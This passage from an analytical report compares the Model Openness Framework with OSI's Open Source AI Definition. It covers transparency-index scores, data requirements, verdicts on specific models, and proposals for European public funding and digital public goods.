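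The correlation is weaker than the averages suggest. The median open-weight developer scored 32 and the median closed one 37, so IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole of the open developers' lead. Both sell mainly to businesses and both wrote their own reports, as did Writer, the only closed developer near the top. Those two features fit the high scores at least as well as open weights do. (IBM is also a partner of the Stanford centre that runs the index, though Wan and colleagues state that this did not affect the scoring.)

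Wan and colleagues also write that the lowest scorer in every edition had a closed model. This is wrong for 2024, when Adept scored lowest with Fuyu-8B, which Bommasani and colleagues list as open-weight.

IBM was the only company to earn the point for releasing code that lets others train and run its model. The MOF requires training code for Class II, so on this evidence none of the other four open-weight flagships could be rated higher than Class III.

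### Can outsiders challenge a score?

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse complained in 2024 that the index "does not open up individual data points for scrutiny or contestation". They contrasted it with their own leaderboard, where anyone can submit a judgement.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse were wrong about how open the index is to scrutiny. Stanford HAI had announced in October 2023 that the team was publishing every company's scores and the reasons for them, and Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's own footnote links to the index's public repository. Stanford has since added company reports, and Stanford CRFM (2025) lists one for each of the 13 companies in the latest edition. The 2024 reports include disclosures that the team considered too weak to earn a point, so readers can judge those decisions. Bommasani and colleagues required companies to state each fact explicitly so that anyone could re-score the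 companies.

The complaint about contesting scores is fairer. In Stanford's accounts of all three editions, only the companies receive draft scores and can dispute them. An outsider who thinks IBM's score of 95 is too generous can publish a different one, but the accounts describe no way for outsiders to get the official score changed. The MOT lets anyone dispute a rating.

This matters because companies have no reason to contest points they did not deserve, only points they missed. The scorers were also lenient in the first two editions, usually rounding half-points up. Outside challenges could correct undeserved points, at least when the dispute is over whether a disclosure meets the criterion. It is often harder to establish whether the disclosure is true. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and confirm that they work, but outsiders have little means of checking what Writer spent on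 training.

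## How does the framework relate to the Open Source AI Definition, and how are the two used?

The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) has a narrower purpose than the MOF, which is to determine whether a developer may call an AI system open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) released version 1.0 in October 2024. Stefano Maffulli, then OSI's executive director, told conference audiences in 2025 that OSI treats open source as a gate rather than a spectrum, according to OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025).

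### What the definition requires

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) starts from the four freedoms that an open licence grants: to use, study, modify and share the system. People can do little of this without the "preferred form" for making modifications, so the developer must also supply it. For ordinary software this form is the source code, and for machine learning it consists of code, parameters and what OSI calls data information.

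The code must cover both training and running the system, show how the developer processed and filtered the data, and have a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI). The parameters, which include the weights, need "OSI-approved terms". OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that OSI chose the looser word "terms" because nobody yet knows which legal mechanism will govern weights. The terms must still permit every use, so the RAIL licence on BLOOM's weights does not qualify.

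The definition requires data information in place of the data itself, in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the training data, including any that cannot be shared, and explain where it came from, what it covers, and how it was selected, labelled and filtered. The developer must also list all publicly available and third-party data and say where to get it, even if there is a fee.

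### What OSI took from the MOF

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) took its list of components from the MOF and decided for itself which ones to require. According to OSI's drafting record, volunteers started with the list from a pre-release version of the framework. In February 2024, four groups studying BLOOM, Llama 2, Pythia and the computer-vision library OpenCV voted on whether people needed each component to use, study, modify and share a system. The combined votes classed architecture, weights, training code, inference code and supporting libraries as "required", preprocessing code as "likely required", training datasets as "maybe required", and model cards and evaluation code as "likely not required".

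The Open Source Initiative's final checklist states that it is "based on" White and colleagues' paper, and it keeps most of the MOF's component names. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* credits both Mozilla's and the Linux Foundation's work on the parts of an AI system. Some people also took part in both projects. Cailean Osborne, a co-author of the MOF, belonged to the Pythia group. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition on the road* (2024) records that Ofer Hermoni of the Linux Foundation helped present the draft in Seattle in April 2024.

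The rule on data changed between drafts. In draft 0.0.7.1, the Open Source Initiative made training datasets optional and asked for information that "may include" their origin and selection. Draft 0.0.9 required at least one of several data components, which the Initiative ranked by importance. The final text specifies what the information must contain and lets the developer choose which documents to use.

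### How the definition maps onto the classes

| MOF component | Lowest MOF class | Status under the OSAID |
|---|---|---|
| Model architecture, final weights | III | Required |
| Technical report, data card | III | Can supply the data information |
| Evaluation results, model card | III | Optional |
| Sample outputs | III (optional) | Optional |
| Training, validation and testing code | II | Required |
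| Inference code, supporting libraries | II | Required |
| Evaluation code, evaluation data | II | Optional |
| Data preprocessing code | I | Required |
| Datasets, research paper | I | Can supply the data information |
| Intermediate weights | I | Named only as something the parameters "might include" |
| Model metadata | I (optional) | Optional |

The Open Source AI Definition's requirements don't correspond to a single cutoff in the MOF's classes, although the Open Source Initiative suggests picturing them as a bar laid across those classes. The definition requires training code, which Class III does not, and preprocessing code, which even Class II does not. But it doesn't require the datasets that Class I does, and it makes optional two documents that every class requires. These differences follow from each scheme's purpose. Test results help people judge a model, which matters to the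 MOF, but people don't need them to modify one.

Heron, the invented Class I model, would drop to Class II but still pass the OSAID if its university laboratory had also trained it on hospital records that it described in full but could not publish. If the laboratory then removed the test results from its paper, Heron would have no MOF class but would still pass the OSAID. Gannet, the invented chat model with the minimum for Class III, has a class but fails the OSAID because its maker withheld the training code.

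A Class I model should normally meet the Open Source AI Definition, since OSI's checklist treats released datasets as meeting the data requirement. Licences could still prevent this, because the MOF's preferred licence for weights is a data licence, while OSI requires terms it has approved. The checklist also requires approved terms for any datasets, although the definition does not, and Class I allows datasets under any licence or none.

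### Verdicts on real models

OSI's volunteers tried the draft definition on models whose developers called them open. The reasons below are the ones OSI gave for each group of models. Its summary did not explain each model separately.

| Verdict | Models | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder, T5 | Met the draft requirements |
| Would probably pass after a change | BLOOM, StarCoder2, Falcon | Unsuitable licence or legal terms |
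| Failed | Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2, Mixtral | Missing components, incompatible terms, or both |

Meta restricts the use of Llama 2 and withholds its source code and training data, while BLOOM fails only because of its licence. Neither model has a MOF class, but OSI's grouping shows that BLOOM's developers could meet the definition by changing the legal terms, whereas Meta would also have to release much more. Amber meets the definition and holds a Class I badge under the MOF. OSI did not judge DeepSeek-R1, which had a Class III rating in January 2025, but the model would fail without its training code.

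These verdicts are weaker evidence than they look. The reviewers worked from drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8, mostly in May 2024, so they never applied the final text's stricter wording on data. Most reviewers could not finish because they could not find the documentation. The developers of Amber and CrystalCoder certified their own models. The Open Source Initiative lists 13 systems under review, but three of them (Arctic, OpenCV and Viking) have no published verdict. StarCoder2 has a verdict but no listed reviewer.

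OSI also had some classifications in mind beforehand. It wanted to know whether a definition that did not require training data would include Pythia, whose dataset faced a legal challenge in the United States, and still exclude Grok, Phi and Llama. This is a sensible way to draft a definition that must fit known cases, but it does not independently test whether the data rule is right.

OSI describes the results as part of a learning process and "not certifications of any kind". It will continue to approve legal documents but will not rate individual systems, so there is no official list of open source AI, and developers who want to use the term have to justify doing so themselves.

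### Must open source AI include the training data?

The Free Software Foundation would call a medical application "nonfree" as a whole if its developer withheld the patient data used in training, although it accepts that using the application could be ethically excusable. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy does not yet know whether respecting users' rights requires training only on publicly available data, and expects a reasonable answer to take at least a decade. Slides by the OSPO Alliance (2025) quote both positions. Other critics want all the data because they think reproducibility, transparency and security depend on it.

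OSI's main reply is that developers can sometimes lawfully train on data that they cannot lawfully share. Patients may agree to let developers train on their records without agreeing to publication. European copyright law allows some training on protected works, but this permission does not extend to redistributing them. "Public domain" also means different things in different countries, so a developer who may lawfully use a work at home cannot promise that someone abroad may do the same. OSI argues that requiring developers to release all their training data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche while proprietary developers trained on everything else.

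This argument is persuasive for hospital records, but less so for a company that could lawfully publish its data and would rather not. The Open Source Initiative's (OSI's) accounts differ on whether such a company may withhold the data. The definition requires a description and a list of sources. OSI's FAQ adds that data anyone may copy and reshare "must be shared", and that a description is enough only for unshareable data. OSI's 2025 conference report also allows information to replace data only when distribution isn't possible. But OSI's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) calls for either the data or a detailed account of it, without that condition. The next version of the definition could usefully settle this.

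OSI also argues that training data is not the equivalent of source code, because people who modify a trained model don't necessarily start from the data. The thousands of models that developers have derived from Llama support this point. But those developers also worked without Meta's training code, so if the ability to modify a model were the only criterion, the OSAID could have much weaker requirements. Some critics quoted by the OSPO Alliance use the Llama derivatives to argue that the definition is too strict.

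The case for releasing training data is stronger when the aim is to study a model. In September 2026 the Open Source Initiative illustrated the value of open source AI with an experiment on OLMo, in which researchers inserted new information into the training data and watched the model memorise or forget it. They needed the full dataset and intermediate training checkpoints. Class I of the MOF requires both, but the OSAID doesn't guarantee either.

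A tiered scheme lets people on both sides describe a model accurately without first agreeing on what "open source" means. They can agree that Heron is Class II if it is trained on hospital records and Class I if it is not. The tiers do not settle which version counts as open source, so anyone who attaches money or legal duties to openness still has to choose which classes qualify. Nor are the tiers neutral about data, since the MOF reserves its highest class for developers who release it. A medical model trained on confidential records can never be Class I, however thoroughly its developer documents it.

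Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) calls the OSAID "take it or leave it" and contrasts it with the MOF's more modular approach. That contrast is accurate for components, but the two schemes are almost equally strict about licences that restrict how weights are used.

### Where revision stands

Version 1.0 was still current on 1 December 2026, although OSI had been discussing an update for more than a year. According to All Things Open's description of a conference session, *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), the session would include news of recommendations to OSI's board for steps towards an update.

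The Open Source Initiative (OSI) concluded from feedback that it needed a programme broader than the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), and in 2026 it started a two-year fellowship with Duke University. The fellowship's workshops are to explore "potential updates or revisions" to the definition, among other subjects, according to OSI's *Open Source AI Fellowship Announced at UN Open Source Week*. OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) invited people to small discussions in Raleigh on 21 October and Barcelona on 27 October, partly to gather views on the OSAID's future. The salons follow the Chatham House Rule, so participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. On 10 November OSI announced that it had held the first salon. OSI has not yet replaced the definition or its data rule.

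### Public funding in Europe

In *Europe and Open Source AI*, Mitchell Baker (2026), a co-founder of the Mozilla project, proposed using both schemes to allocate public money. Projects would have to meet the OSAID to receive public funding. Those that are in higher MOF classes or meet the Digital Public Goods Alliance's standard for AI would get more money and computing time. Baker expects the meaning of "open source AI" to stay unsettled for some time and thinks Europe should start building anyway. The AI and Society Institute at the École normale supérieure in Paris published the report in July 2026, a month after the European Commission announced its Open Source Strategy.

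The attraction is that the European Union could begin with documents that already exist. But Baker treats the MOF as a measure of how far a project goes beyond the OSAID, and the MOF's classes only partly measure that. A project that meets the OSAID has already released more code than Class III requires, so Class III doesn't show that it went further. Such a project could also fail to qualify for any class because it lacks a model card, although that is easy to fix. The main reward would be for Class I, which requires releasing the datasets, and medical projects could not earn it because their data is confidential. A funder might therefore want a separate bonus for projects that document confidential data unusually well.

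To prevent open-washing, Baker also wants a public body to publish criteria for the open-source exemptions in the EU's AI Act. The exemption from some documentation duties requires a free and open-source licence and public access to the weights, with information on the model's architecture and use. It doesn't require training code. Gannet would probably meet those conditions, so a developer could get the exemption for a model that OSI would not call open source.

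### Digital public goods

The UN-backed Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA) keeps a registry of open technologies that serve the UN's development goals. Its standard has nine indicators, including an open licence, privacy and doing no harm by design. In 2025 the DPGA updated the standard for AI after recommendations from a working group it ran with UNICEF.

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University study for the Asian Development Bank, examined how well this works. It reports that the working group recommended a binary test of whether a model release meets the OSAID. The group also recommended rejecting RAIL licences because they are hard to enforce and do not prevent harm well. It wanted developers to release as much data as possible and to offer samples, synthetic data or controlled access where they could not release everything.

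Baker, by contrast, writes that the DPGA's standard requires all the data used in a system. The two accounts may differ because Stinckwich and colleagues describe recommendations, while Baker describes the standard itself. If Baker is right, a developer could satisfy the OSAID with a description of confidential data and still be unable to register the system with the DPGA.

Stinckwich and colleagues reviewed existing work, conducted interviews and surveyed 37 people. They found that participants tended to see openness as a spectrum, and they recommend that the DPGA adopt the MOF as its reference for assessing openness. They support using it as a shared vocabulary for comparing models, not as a pass-or-fail test. Because a registry has to accept or reject each application, the DPGA would still need a separate threshold. With only 37 respondents, the survey is better evidence of what worries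 people in the field than of how many hold each view.

Few AI systems have reached the stage where the choice of test matters. The registry held 241 verified goods at the start of 2026, but in late 2025 it had only a few AI submissions under tentative review. In a foreword to the study, the university's rector writes that the DPGA had not formally recognised any of them.

### Has anyone tested the MOF?

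Baker and Stinckwich and colleagues recommend the MOF, and Kluwer Copyright Blog uses it as a point of comparison, but this is not evidence that people can apply it reliably. The MOF's own authors wrote much of the detailed material on using it, including Osborne's 2025 slides and Le Hors's 2026 slides.

OSI's 2024 review is probably the closest the component list has come to an outside trial, although Osborne took part in that too. The volunteers' main difficulty was finding the components. OSI concluded that developers have to help, because they are best placed to list what they released and on what terms. This supports the MOF's decision to have developers declare their own components, but it also suggests that the public will struggle to catch false declarations.

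White and colleagues do not present a MOF class as a measure of public benefit or safety, so several objections to openness schemes apply to the MOF only weakly. For example, Stinckwich and colleagues correctly point out that an openly licensed system may still be useless to people who lack computing power or data in their own language, and that a licence cannot ensure a system does no harm.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) warns that its checklist, "being based on the MOF", is closely tied to generative AI and that the components are not general enough for all machine learning. White and colleagues, however, offer the framework for machine-learning models in general. OpenCV was the obvious test of the checklist outside generative AI, but OSI published no verdict on it.

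The MOF also assesses only models, not the systems built with them. Mozilla Foundation's *Technical Readout Columbia Convening on Openness and AI*, which came out of a 2024 meeting, counts hardware among the components that shape how a model works, and notes that people reach models through many kinds of interface. Stinckwich and colleagues similarly object that tests of model releases do not fully cover online services or systems that people assemble locally from several sources. A hospital might build a triage tool from one company's model, another's fine-tuning data and its own software. Patients could learn very little about how open that tool is from the model's MOF class.
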